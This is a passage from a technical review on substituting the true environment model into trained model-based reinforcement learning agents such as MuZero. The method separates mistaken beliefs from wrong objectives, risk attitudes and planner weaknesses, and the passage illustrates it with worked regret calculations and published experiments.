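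Stored average rewards cause a similar problem. Suppose the parcel robot earns 10 for getting through the door and believes that the door is open four times in ten. If it stores only the average, it records a reward of 4 for trying the door. When the experimenter corrects the probability to seven in ten, the average should rise to 7, but the robot will keep using 4. The experimenter has to recompute the average from the reward for each outcome.

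Robot controllers often use model predictive control, in which the agent plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) uses a planner that samples action sequences close to its current plan. It runs each sequence through a neural network that predicts the next state, then moves the plan towards the sequences that earn the most reward. To substitute the true model, the experimenter runs the sampled sequences through the physics simulator instead. This planner has no value estimate at the end of the plan, so no learned prediction of future reward remains after the swap.

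The planner's settings, such as the number of sequences it samples, are part of the agent, so they have to stay the same when the model is replaced. Lutter and colleagues tuned theirs on the true model and held them fixed for every learned model. This isolates the effect of the model, although the tuning may favour the true one. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also ran the same types of planner with true and learned dynamics, but tuned each algorithm separately, so the planner may have changed along with the model. An experimenter who wants to explain a finished agent's behaviour should keep the agent's existing settings.

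Some of these agents use several networks to predict the next state and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the networks' predictions disagree. The penalty in effect makes the agent cautious about the unknown. Replacing the networks with a simulator leaves no disagreement to penalize, so it removes this caution along with the networks' errors. The experimenter can preserve the caution by still using the old networks to compute the penalty.

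### Tree search in a hidden space

MuZero is harder to change because its model predicts hidden states, and a simulator cannot produce those. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran trained MuZero agents with the simulator inside the search while the value function and policy prior stayed as they were. Their pseudocode has a single line in which the search asks for the result of an action, and this is where the simulator goes. The agent's network then has to encode each new observation:

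1. The search picks an action at some position in its tree, and the program restores a saved copy of the simulator at that position.
2. The simulator carries out the action and returns the next observation.
3. The agent's encoder turns this observation, with the ones before it, into a hidden state.
4. The value function and policy prior evaluate the hidden state, and the search continues as usual.

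The encoder needs recent history as well as the latest observation. In the original Atari version, described by Schrittwieser and colleagues, it takes the last 32 frames and 32 actions, so each position in the search tree must store its own history. The value function and policy prior should work on freshly encoded states, because MuZero's training includes these as well as states that the model has predicted several steps ahead. The simulator must also provide the search with the legal moves and indicate when the game is over.

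The line of code that returns the next state also returns the reward. If the experimenter takes both from the simulator, the swap also corrects any mistake in what MuZero has learned to treat as rewarding, so a wrong objective could disappear along with the wrong beliefs. An experimenter who wants to test the objective should therefore take only the observation from the simulator and keep the network's own reward prediction.

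The simulator can also give the search too much information. Hamrick and colleagues point out that theirs contained facts the agent could not see on the screen, such as when the ghosts in Ms. Pacman would stop being edible. The true model should give the search only the correct probabilities. In a game with chance events, the simulator must also draw fresh random numbers, or the search will have access to the outcomes that are actually going to happen.

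### Substitution at decision time and retraining

All of these procedures change a trained agent only when it makes a decision. An experimenter could instead train a new agent with the true model from the start, as was done with AlphaZero, but that agent would learn a different value function and policy prior. Comparing AlphaZero with MuZero, as Schrittwieser and colleagues did in Go, shows how a perfect model affects performance when used throughout training, but it doesn't explain MuZero's choices.

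The two methods can give very different results. Retraining with the true probabilities would correct the earlier agent that had learned to value its gambles at about 45, but substituting them at decision time cannot. In MuZero, much of the model's influence has already passed into other parts of the agent by the end of training. In tests by Hamrick and colleagues, agents that used search only during training and then acted on the policy prior alone kept about 90% of the full program's performance.

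A compromise is to freeze the reward function and refit only the value function under the true model. If a deviation persists after the ordinary substitution but disappears after this refitting, the value function probably still reflected the learned model's beliefs.

### Three measures of regret

Suppose an agent faces the usual choice between a sure 50 and a chance $p$ of winning 100. The agent is pessimistic, believing the chance is only $0.8p$, and risk-averse, valuing an amount $x$ at $\sqrt{x}$. The sure 50 is therefore worth 7.07 to it, and the 100 is worth 10. It gambles when $0.8p \times 10$ exceeds 7.07, so its decision threshold is $p = 0.884$. The threshold would be 0.707 if the agent had true beliefs but the same risk aversion, and 0.625 if it were equally pessimistic but not risk-averse.

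If every $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, an agent with threshold $t$ above 0.5 loses $100p - 50$ at each $p$ between 0.5 and $t$. Its expected regret is

$$\int_{0.5}^{t} (100p - 50)\,dp = 50\,(t - 0.5)^2,$$

and the same formula holds for thresholds below 0.5, where the agent gambles too readily. The unaltered agent's regret, its total regret, is 7.37 points per choice. The regret after the true-model substitution is 2.14.

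The third measure is the regret after the reverse substitution. The experimenter gives the agent's beliefs to an exact solver, a program that finds the best action for the intended objective if those beliefs are true, and then scores that action with the true probabilities. A solver given $0.8p$ in place of $p$ gambles when $p$ is above 0.625, so the regret is 0.78.

These measures fill three cells of a two-by-two design:

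| | Agent's own planner | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 7.37 | 0.78 |
| True model | 2.14 | 0 |

The top left cell is what the agent loses in ordinary use, and the bottom left is what it would still lose if it knew the true model. The top right is what a decision-maker with no other flaw would lose by holding the agent's beliefs. The bottom right is zero by definition, but running it is a useful check because any other result means that the solver or the scoring contains a mistake. Besides replacing the agent's planner, the solver applies the intended objective and ignores risk, so the 2.14 could come from the agent's planner, its objective or its risk attitude. In this example it comes from the risk attitude, but only because the agent was built that way.

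Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the reverse substitution to study language models. They ask a model for a probability $\hat{p}$ and, separately, for an action $\hat{a}$. They then compute the best action under the true probability, $a^*$, and the best action if the reported probability were true, $a^{\hat{p}}$. With $L(a, p^*)$ for the average loss from action $a$ under the true probability $p^*$, they define

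$$R_{\text{total}} = L(\hat{a}, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*), \qquad R_{\text{belief}} = L(a^{\hat{p}}, p^*) - L(a^*, p^*).$$

$R_{\text{belief}}$ is the regret after the reverse substitution, and the rest of the total is the optimisation residual. To average over decisions with different stakes, each quantity is divided by the largest regret that any single choice could produce, which is 50 in the example. The reported probability may not be the one the model acts on, so the residual can include this mismatch as well as poor decision-making.

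Vatsa and Eiers did the reverse in a simulated coding task where they knew every probability, keeping a language model's beliefs but replacing its way of choosing moves. When the model chose its own moves, it took between 32.2 and 33.0 minutes per task. When a solver chose them using the model's probability estimates, the time fell to 29.9 minutes, the same as with the true probabilities. To the precision reported, the model's beliefs were good enough for optimal decisions, and its way of choosing accounted for the extra two or three minutes.

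The reverse substitution, which gives the learned model to an exact solver, is less reliable when the beliefs are stored in a neural network. An exact solver evaluates every action sequence, including those the agent would never try. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model is least accurate for those sequences, and that the policy prior steers the search away from them. Using a solver without a policy prior can therefore overstate how much the agent's beliefs hurt its performance.

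The belief–action gap that Okcu and colleagues measure is easy to confuse with these quantities. They score each action using the agent's own estimated belief about its state and values inferred from its choices, then divide the expected loss into two parts. The belief–action gap is the loss compared with the best single action under that belief, and the other part is what the agent would gain by learning its true state. An agent that acts consistently on a badly mistaken belief has no belief–action gap, though its regret under the true probabilities may be large.

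### How much of the loss comes from beliefs?

Correcting the pessimistic agent's beliefs lowers its regret from 7.37 to 2.14, so beliefs appear to account for 71% of the loss. But if the experimenter removes the dislike of risk before correcting the beliefs, the regret has already fallen to 0.78 by the time the beliefs change. Beliefs then account for only 11%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because many of the agent's mistakes have two causes:

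| True chance of success | What would correct the choice | Regret from this range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 to 0.625 | Only both corrections together | 0.78 |
| 0.625 to 0.707 | Removing the dislike of risk | 1.36 |
| 0.707 to 0.884 | Either correction alone | 5.22 |

Most of the loss lies in the last range, where either correction is enough by itself, so all the credit goes to the one made first. Between 0.500 and 0.625 both are needed, so the credit goes to the one made last.

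Published splits usually make the corrections in only one order. Sun and colleagues' method corrects beliefs last, so it would attribute 0.78 of the example's 7.37 points to beliefs and leave 6.59 in the residual. Vatsa and Eiers corrected beliefs first in a test of stock ordering (higher scores are better). Better beliefs about demand and delivery times raised a standard ordering rule's score from 0.445 to 0.531, and a better decision rule then raised it to 0.611. Vatsa and Eiers conclude that the beliefs and the rule contributed about equally. Changing the rule first might have given a different split, and checking this would require running the better rule with the original beliefs.

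Financial forecasters face the same difficulty when explaining why two forecasts differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the usual practice of replacing inputs one at a time, which accounts for the whole difference, but the amount credited to each input can vary greatly with the order. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies it to banks' forecasts of loan losses. The method starts with the actual default rate, loss per default and rate of early repayment, then replaces them with the bank's estimates, much like starting with an optimal agent and adding flaws one by one.

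The two flaws can be corrected in either order. Correcting the pessimistic agent's beliefs reduces the loss by 5.22 points if done first and 0.78 if done last. The average, 3.00 points, is attributed to its beliefs and makes up 41% of the loss. The other 4.37 points, or 59%, are attributed to its risk attitude. Averaging avoids having to choose an order, and the shares add up to the total loss.

The average still leaves three problems. One is that it divides every shared loss equally, as *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) points out, and nothing about the agent justifies an equal split. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares such a joint effect to instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. Assigning half the enjoyment of the coffee to the water has no useful meaning.

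The shares also depend on which causes the experimenter lists. In an example from *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024), a factor's Shapley value equals its total effect when it is the only factor listed. When a second factor is added, the first factor's value falls by half of any interaction between the two. Similarly, if an experimenter counts the planner and the risk attitude as separate causes, a loss that any one of three corrections would remove is split into thirds. The share for beliefs then shrinks even though the agent has not changed.

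Finally, the average of 3.00 points does not predict the result of any actual correction. Correcting this agent's beliefs saves 5.22 points if it still dislikes risk and 0.78 if it does not. Anyone deciding whether to collect better data for the agent needs the 5.22 figure, because the existing agent dislikes risk. Reporting all four cells is therefore best, with the averaged split as an optional summary.

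### When two errors cancel

An agent with the same dislike of risk might also be optimistic, believing that the chance of success is $1.41p$, capped at 1. It gambles when $1.41p \times 10$ exceeds 7.07, which means when $p$ is above 0.501. Its regret is almost exactly zero, so an observer would see no deviation to explain.

The two-by-two design exposes both errors. With true beliefs, the agent's threshold rises to 0.707 and its regret to 2.14, so better information would make its decisions worse. With the optimistic beliefs in an exact solver, the threshold falls to 0.355 and the regret is 1.06. An experimenter who tested only agents that behave badly would miss this agent.

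The total loss here is zero, so it can't be divided into percentages. The averaged split assigns −0.54 points to beliefs and +0.54 to the risk attitude. In the terms of Sun and colleagues, the agent has a belief loss of 1.06 and an optimisation residual of −1.06, so it acts better than its beliefs imply it should. They suggest that a negative residual may arise when a model acts on a different belief from the one it reports. It can also arise, as it does here, when an agent acts on exactly the belief it reports and a second error happens to offset the first.

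### Controls

A change in behaviour after the substitution may come from the way the experimenter connected the new model. To check this, the experimenter can run the learned model through the same connection. The agent should then behave as it did before the substitution, apart from random variation. MuZero has to be modified for this check, because its learned model produces hidden states while the new connection expects observations. Hamrick and colleagues trained a version that also reconstructs observations, and its performance was much the same. In such an agent, the experimenter can send the learned model's predicted observations through the encoder in the same way as the simulator's.

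Another check is to introduce the true model gradually, using

$$P_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{P} + \lambda P,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the true model. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, the pessimistic agent's regret falls from 7.37 to 5.51, 4.08, 2.98 and 2.14. For the optimistic agent it climbs from zero to 0.38 at the halfway point and then to 2.14. Regret that changes smoothly in this way is what one would expect if beliefs are responsible. A sudden jump at a small $\lambda$ would suggest a faulty connection, or a simulator that reveals something it should not. With a neural dynamics model, the experimenter should pick one of the two models at random for each predicted step, with probability $\lambda$ for the true one. Averaging their predictions could put the robot halfway inside a wall.

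Removing other learned parts helps to locate the cause of any behaviour that persists with the true model. He et al. tested both the learned and true models with the learned policy prior and with a uniform one that favours no action. They also replaced the value function with random play inside the model, for up to 16, 32 or 128 steps depending on the game. With the true model, a uniform prior and random play, the search has no learned parts. Given enough simulations, it can stand in for an exact solver in a game too large to solve. Hamrick et al. removed the policy prior by using breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. When this search used the simulator as its model, its only learned part was the value function.

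The most informative control is to run the whole test on agents whose flaws the experimenter has built in. A risk-neutral agent that believes $0.8p$ should move from a threshold of 0.625 to 0.5 when it receives the true model. An agent with true beliefs and square-root utility should stay at 0.707. If the test gives the same result for both, its result for an unknown agent is weak evidence. Including the optimistic, risk-averse agent also makes sense, because a test that checks only for improvement would fail on it.

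*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) builds this kind of control into a study of language models playing games with hidden information. At every decision, it scores how far the model's stated belief is from the correct one and whether the action is the best response to that stated belief. It scores a deliberately uninformed agent and an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly in the same way, to set the bottom and top of the scale. The belief question comes after the action and does not mention it, so the model cannot adjust its stated belief to justify what it did. However, the belief question assumes an opponent whom nobody can exploit, while the action question describes no opponent, so a model could answer both sensibly and still appear inconsistent.

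## What has happened when planning agents were given the true model?

Planning agents have usually scored higher with the true model. In some experiments the score barely changed, while in others it rose several-fold. The size of the gain depended heavily on how accurate the learned model already was, and on whether the agent had a learned value function that let it plan without predicting far ahead.

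### Longer searches in Go

In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested whether MuZero's learned model would still work in searches much longer than the ones it trained with. Each training search in Go ran 800 simulations and took about 0.1 seconds. After training, they gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move and gave the same thinking times to AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules. MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero all the way to 10 seconds. If small errors in the learned model had piled up in the longer searches, MuZero should have fallen behind as the thinking time grew.

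Any mistaken beliefs MuZero had about Go therefore seem to have weakened its play only slightly. The evidence is indirect, because AlphaZero is a separately trained program. Its neural network also did more computation per position, with 20 blocks of layers to MuZero's 16, and a difference between the networks could hide the effect of a difference between the models.

Longer searches helped much less in Atari games than in Go. Scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move and then declined slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues presumed that the learned model was less accurate in Atari. They did not test this by using the real game in MuZero's search, but another DeepMind team did the following year.

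### The simulator inside MuZero's search

Hamrick and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on seven tasks, with ten trained MuZero agents for each. The tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pac-Man called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and three simulated bodies to move or balance. After training, each agent searched with its learned model and then with the simulator, using up to 625 simulations per move, compared with 50 or fewer during training.

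Searches of 25 or more simulations with the simulator beat the ordinary agent's score by a median of only about 2 percentage points. The longest searches with the learned model, at 625 simulations, fell short of that score by a median of 4.7 points. At that search length, replacing the learned model with the true one therefore improved scores by more than 2 points, though the improvement was still modest.

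The results differed greatly among the tasks, which the median does not show. In Minipacman, longer searches made the agents worse with the learned model and better with the simulator, which is good evidence that errors in the model caused the decline. In Hero, more search made no clear difference with either. Scores in Ms. Pacman more than doubled with the simulator at 625 simulations. That fits the 2019 guess about Atari, but some of the gain may have come from hidden information about the ghosts that the simulator revealed.

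Mistaken beliefs may have caused more than 2% of these agents' regret, even though correcting them gained only 2 points. Nobody can calculate the regret in most of the tasks because the best possible score is unknown. In Sokoban, where the score is the percentage of puzzles solved, the ordinary agent already scored 96. Perfect beliefs could add at most 4 points, so a small gain might remove most of the regret.

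### Perfect predictions and bad moves

The same agents performed far worse when Hamrick and colleagues replaced their usual tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior, whether the search used the learned model or the simulator. In Sokoban the agent has five possible actions, so a search of five simulations looks one step ahead along each of them and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Even with the simulator, which predicted exactly where each action led, the agent played substantially worse than when it followed its policy prior without any search.

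The value function is probably the cause. It learned from the agent's own games, in which bad moves were rare, so its estimates are unreliable for positions that follow them. Breadth-first search visits all those positions, and this version kept the highest value it found instead of an average.

Suppose that one of five moves is worth 10 and the other four are worth nothing. The value function is right about the good move, but its estimate for each bad move can miss by up to 15 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. Each bad move then has a one-in-six chance of looking better than the good one. The chance that at least one of the four does so is

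$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^4 \approx 0.52,$$

so the agent will choose a bad move about half the time. Its usual search makes this mistake less often because the policy prior steers it away from moves that it has rarely played.

### Mazes the agents had never seen

The value function also limited how much the true model helped in unfamiliar mazes. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and then scores dropped sharply. Searching with the true simulator gave somewhat better scores, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But these scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the test mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

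In a new maze, the simulator corrects the agent's predictions of what each move will do, but not the value function's estimates of future reward, which the agent learned in the old mazes. Hamrick and colleagues infer that search in a difficult environment is ineffective without a value function or policy prior that also works there. They add that if the value function and policy prior do work in new situations, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

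These agents had the intended objective and perfect predictions, and they still performed poorly in new mazes. So if an agent still shows a large deviation in an unfamiliar environment after being given the true model, that is weak evidence that its objective is wrong.

### Search without a value function

He and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) found a much larger benefit from the true model. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without chance events, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. In all these tests, they replaced the value function with random play inside the model.

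With the uniform prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search in the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The policy prior helped. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, search in the learned model then did better than following the policy prior without search, given enough simulations, but search in the true model brought much greater improvement. In Breakout, search in the learned model never did better than the policy prior alone.

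These results may differ from the median gain of 2 points because the two teams used the model differently. The agents that Hamrick and colleagues tested still had a value function to estimate later rewards. He and colleagues ran a search without one, so it had to predict those rewards itself, over as many as 16 steps in Cart Pole, 32 in Breakout and 128 in Lunar Lander. The agents had learned to predict only 10, 5 and 10 steps ahead, respectively.

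Errors compound quickly over such distances. If a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, and one wrong step spoils everything after it, a 5-step prediction is correct about 90% of the time and a 128-step prediction less than 8% of the time. A value function that takes over after a few steps hides most of the effect of these errors.

The comparisons also used different baselines. Hamrick and colleagues measured the gain over finished agents' full performance, including search, while He and colleagues tested agents at several stages of training and compared them with the policy prior. The latter group suggests that search may have added little in the earlier study because the finished agents' policy priors were already close to optimal, which would leave less for a better model to improve.

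Another of their tests shows why a learned model may fail to improve an agent's policy. They used the model from one stage of training to predict the rewards of the same agent's policy at another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later. Searching for longer in such a model does not help, because it mispredicts the rewards of the behaviour that the search needs to find.

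The 2020 experiment is closer to true-model substitution because it left the value function in place. It estimates how much performance an existing agent loses because its model is inaccurate. The later experiment measures how good the model is when the agent has little else to rely on. Together, they suggest that an agent can have quite inaccurate beliefs and lose little performance because of them in ordinary use.

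### Simulated robots

Controllers that plan without a value function lack this protection. In 2019, Wang and colleagues compared learned and true dynamics in simulated robots that earned reward mainly for moving forward. Both used the same kind of sampling planner. The table gives average scores over four runs and includes the learned models at two stages of training.

| Robot | Learned, after 200,000 steps | Learned, after 1 million steps | True dynamics |
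|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,795 | 2,876 | 14,777 |
| Walker2D | 260 | 1,932 | 7,720 |
| Hopper | 1,125 | 288 | 3,232 |
| Ant | 1,166 | 1,675 | 12,115 |

The HalfCheetah result with true dynamics is unreliable because its standard deviation across runs was 13,964, almost as large as the average. The other three results varied much less, and in those the final score with the true dynamics was between four and eleven times the score with the learned model. Tuning each program separately may have contributed to the gap, but a wrong objective cannot have, because every planner had the correct reward function.

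More experience did not reliably close the gap. With five times as much data, the HalfCheetah score barely changed and the Hopper score fell. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Prediction errors accumulate over time, especially in states the agent has not visited. The agent also collects its own data, so if a mistaken model makes it behave poorly, it may get little of the experience that would correct the model.

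Scores depended on the planner as well as the model. A simpler planner, which tries random action sequences and picks the best, scored −1,641 in Walker2D with the true dynamics, while the better planner scored 260 with a learned model and only 200,000 steps of data. An experimenter who gave the simpler planner the true model would still see a very large deviation, and would be wrong to blame it on the objective.

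An agent given the true dynamics can still hold other mistaken beliefs. When Wang and colleagues added random noise to what the HalfCheetah controllers observed, the score fell from 14,777 to about 1,640 with true dynamics and from 2,795 to about 1,880 with learned dynamics. The runs varied too much to establish that the learned version was better under noise. The drop with true dynamics makes sense because a planner that is wrong about the robot's current position will make bad plans even if it can predict perfectly what follows from any given position.

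### When a learned model is nearly good enough

Lutter and colleagues found a far smaller gap in 2021, when they ran the same planner with learned models and with the true one. In four of their five tasks, the learned models scored only slightly below the true model. Those four tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a robotic finger, catching a ball in a cup, and walking.

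The training data may explain much of the difference from the 2019 results. Lutter and colleagues trained the models on 500 episodes from another agent, recorded at five stages of its training, instead of letting each planner gather its own experience. The recordings ranged from random movements to expert ones, so the models had examples of good behaviour from the start. Models trained only on random movements usually did worse. In the cart-pole task, a planner using such a model could swing the pole up but not keep it balanced, because the random movements had never produced a balanced pole. Someone who saw only this behaviour might think that balancing was not part of the agent's objective.

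The fifth task was to make a humanoid figure stand, and every learned model failed at it. The planner found sequences of actions that, according to the model, would leave the humanoid floating in midair. In the ball-and-cup task, it sometimes tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. These plans came from a correct reward function and false beliefs about physics, though they look like the product of bizarre preferences. A planner searches for the plans that the model scores most highly, so it tends to find ones that the model overrates.

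An experimenter can detect this kind of error without replacing the model. Lutter and colleagues compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it received. With learned models, the planner often predicted too much reward, and with the humanoid it did so at almost every step. With the true model, it rarely did. An agent that pursues a strange objective with accurate beliefs should get roughly the reward it predicts, at least by its own measure of reward, so rewards that persistently fall short of its predictions point to mistaken beliefs.

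The average error of a model's predictions was a poor guide to how much the errors hurt performance. In the ball-and-cup task, planning succeeded only with models that predicted in coarse steps of about a twentieth of a second, even though these models had roughly ten times the prediction error of models with finer steps. Precise predictions after the ball hits the cup hardly matter for catching it, as long as the model does not let the ball pass through the side. An experimenter therefore cannot just measure the accuracy of the agent's beliefs instead of substituting the true model.

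Lutter and colleagues also kept a learned model fixed and changed the task. They trained models of a two-legged walker on recordings of it standing, walking or running, and used each model to plan for all three tasks. The scores are out of 1,000:

| Recordings used to train the model | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 898 | 854 | 395 |
| Walking | 931 | 869 | 504 |
| Running | 865 | 840 | 465 |
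| None (true model) | 968 | 921 | 590 |

The model trained on walking came within 4% of the true model's score for standing and 6% for walking, but fell 15% short for running. The beliefs were the same in all three cases, and the objective determined how much their errors lowered the score. Therefore, even if substituting the true model changes little in one task, the agent's beliefs may still be too inaccurate for another. The model trained on standing did worst of all at running, reaching about two-thirds of the true model's score, presumably because its recordings contained no fast movement.

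### A perfect model during training

Some agents use a model only while they learn and then act without planning. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023), in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave such agents the simulator throughout training to find out how much faster they would learn. This experiment retrains the agents instead of replacing their model at decision time, but it shows how much mistaken beliefs hold back policy learning.

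The method they studied, value expansion, improves the estimates from which the agent learns. It uses the model to imagine $H$ steps ahead and then adds a learned value for the state it reaches. Leaving out a bonus for varied behaviour, the estimate for an action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q^H(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H V(s_H).$$

An agent can use this estimate to train its value function or its policy. Longer predictions should help if the model is accurate, because they make the estimate depend more on predicted rewards and less on the learned value $V$.

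Palenicek and colleagues tried prediction horizons from 0 to 30 steps on five simulated control tasks, with nine runs of each. The agents learned almost as quickly with a learned model as with the simulator. Performance usually peaked at about five steps, and longer predictions did not improve it further, even when they were perfect. When the agents used the estimates to train their policies directly, long predictions often made learning unstable with both the simulator and the learned model.

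The follow-up paper, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), added four small Atari-style games and combined the results across tasks. The perfect model helped only when the agents used it to train the value function, and the best final performance was then about 20% higher than without any imagined steps. A model-free method that corrects its estimates with past experience from the real environment did about as well as using the learned model.

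The gains may be so small because most of the estimate still comes from a value function that the agent has not yet learned properly, even when a perfect model corrects the rewards along the way. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learned value has a weight of 0.95 in the formula after five steps and 0.74 after thirty. Palenicek and colleagues conclude only that the model's accuracy is not the bottleneck. They caution that a poor model would still do harm, but their learned models were good enough that removing the remaining errors made little difference.

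Their conclusion applies only to value expansion. They left out Dyna-style methods, which train an agent on imagined experience as though it were real. A perfect model would give such an agent unlimited real experience, so the benefit is obvious in advance.

### Agents with known goals

All these researchers wanted to know how well agents perform and what limits them. They chose the rewards themselves and used agents designed to maximise the average total reward, so they had little reason to suspect the objective when an agent with the true model still fell short. They usually attributed the loss to the agent's search or its value estimates. Someone testing an agent with unknown goals could not rule out the objective so easily.

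None of these experiments included an agent with a known wrong goal or a known aversion to risk, so they provide no direct evidence that true-model substitution can detect either one. They do show that large deviations can remain even when an agent has the right goal and the true model.

Risk attitudes would also have been hard to detect in most of the environments. Hamrick and colleagues describe their environments as mostly deterministic, and He and colleagues used only games without chance events. If each action has one certain outcome and the agent has the true model, a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one will rank the actions the same way. MuZero's original model also predicts a single next state for each action, so it has no explicit probabilities for next states that an experimenter could correct.

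When Hamrick and colleagues ran breadth-first search with the simulator, the rewards must have come from the simulator too, since the value function was the only learned part. Those rewards would have corrected a wrong goal along with any wrong beliefs, which is another reason a wrong goal could have gone unnoticed. For example, a MuZero agent that had learned to expect a reward where a coin used to be might have changed course.

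## What can a deviation that survives the true model mean?

If an agent still departs from the optimal policy after a true-model substitution that leaves none of its old beliefs in place, mistaken beliefs are not the cause. At least five possible causes remain: its reward function, its discount rate or planning horizon, its risk attitude, its planner, and randomness in its choices. The deviation alone does not show that the agent wants the wrong thing or dislikes risk, because a planner that overlooks the best action can produce the same behaviour. Follow-up tests that change the task can often separate these explanations, since each implies a different change in behaviour.

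### Five ways to refuse a good gamble

Suppose an agent knows that a gamble has a 55% chance of paying 100 and still takes a sure 50. Five different agents might do this:

- An agent with the wrong reward function loses 25 points whenever a gamble fails, a penalty its designers never intended. It values the gamble at $0.55 \times 100 - 0.45 \times 25 = 43.75$.
- An agent discounts each step by a factor of 0.99, although its designers intended no discounting. The gamble pays 18 steps later than the sure 50, which reduces its value to about 46.
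- A risk-averse agent averages the worst 80% of outcomes, and values the gamble at 43.75.
- An agent with a weak planner overlooks the best way to collect its winnings. It expects to bring home only five-sixths of them, so it values the gamble at about 46.
- An agent with random choices usually picks the better option, but not always. If it takes the gamble with probability $1/(1+e^{-d/10})$, where $d$ is the gamble's advantage in points, it will refuse this one 38% of the time.

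The first four agents all have a decision threshold of 0.6. The penalty agent and the risk-averse agent also assign the same value to this gamble at every probability of success above 0.2, so varying the odds cannot distinguish them.

A short planning horizon resembles discounting but has a more abrupt effect. An agent that plans only ten steps ahead, with no estimate of later rewards, gives no value to a payoff 18 steps away and refuses the gamble at any odds. The discounting agent's threshold rises gradually with the delay, from 0.5 with no wait to 0.6 at 18 steps and 0.72 at 36. An experimenter can tell the two apart by varying the delay.

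An experimenter can easily measure randomness by offering the same choice many times. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge how risky a situation was and then make a decision (*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*). When a model gave similar risk judgements, its most common decision accounted for between 80% and nearly 100% of its choices, averaged over three kinds of task. Grok 4's figure in a hospital triage task was only 66%, so a single triage decision from it would not reliably show what it usually chooses.

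### A perfect model and a failed search

Hamrick and colleagues found that breadth-first search could make agents play badly even with a perfect simulator, probably because the agents' value estimates were wrong. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) show that search can fail even when both the model and the value function are perfect.

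Their example is a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. In each state, one of the agent's $A$ actions moves it a step forward and all the others send it to a dead end that it can never leave. The planner tries $m$ random sequences of $n$ actions in the true model and picks the one with the highest value. Only one possible sequence in $A^n$ stays on the chain, so the planner finds it with probability

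$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

With 10 actions and 1,000 samples, this chance is about 0.63 for a search three steps deep and about one in ten million for a search ten steps deep. Ten times as many samples would raise the ten-step chance only to one in a million.

The perfect value function does not help because the planner uses it only at the end of each sampled sequence, when almost every sequence has already reached the dead end. As Chang and colleagues note, an agent that acted on the value function directly would avoid the problem. It could compare the states one step ahead and choose correctly every time.

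This planner is unusually crude. Modern planners use a learned policy to suggest promising actions and often look only about three steps ahead, partly to keep the number of possible sequences manageable. The example shows that a planner can fail with perfect information, but not how often real planners do.

Chang and colleagues compared two programs that control simulated robots. TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead in a learned model and adds a learned value for the state it expects to reach. MR.Q learns a similar model, but only to help its networks represent the task. It acts on a learned policy without searching. The researchers added TD-MPC2's search procedure to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2, then measured how each program's score changed.

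The two learned models were about equally accurate, yet search had opposite effects. In 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, search improved TD-MPC2 in 11 and made MR.Q worse in all 12. When the task was to make a humanoid stand, search raised TD-MPC2's score by 234 points and lowered MR.Q's by 757, on a scale of about 1,000, even though MR.Q's predictions of total reward had only a tenth of TD-MPC2's error. But in five tasks from another benchmark, Gym, search hurt each program in four.

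Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to overestimated values. When search chooses the agent's actions during training, the value function learns from the states and actions that the search visits. But each update estimates what would follow if the agent acted on its learned policy from then on, and that policy often chooses different actions than the search does. The value function must therefore estimate the value of actions for which it has little data. Some of these estimates are too high, and a search for the highest value tends to select those actions.

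Adding search to MR.Q increased overestimation in nearly every task the researchers measured. The only task in which search helped MR.Q was the one with the least overestimation. To test whether overestimation explained the harm from search, the researchers trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate. On the Gym tasks, MR.Q had an average normalised score of 1.46 without search and 0.67 with it. The modified program, MRS.Q, scored 1.54 with search. MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in a few other settings, but reducing its value functions from ten to two, with the rest unchanged, lowered its score by 0.63. This is good evidence that overestimation caused much of the harm in those tasks.

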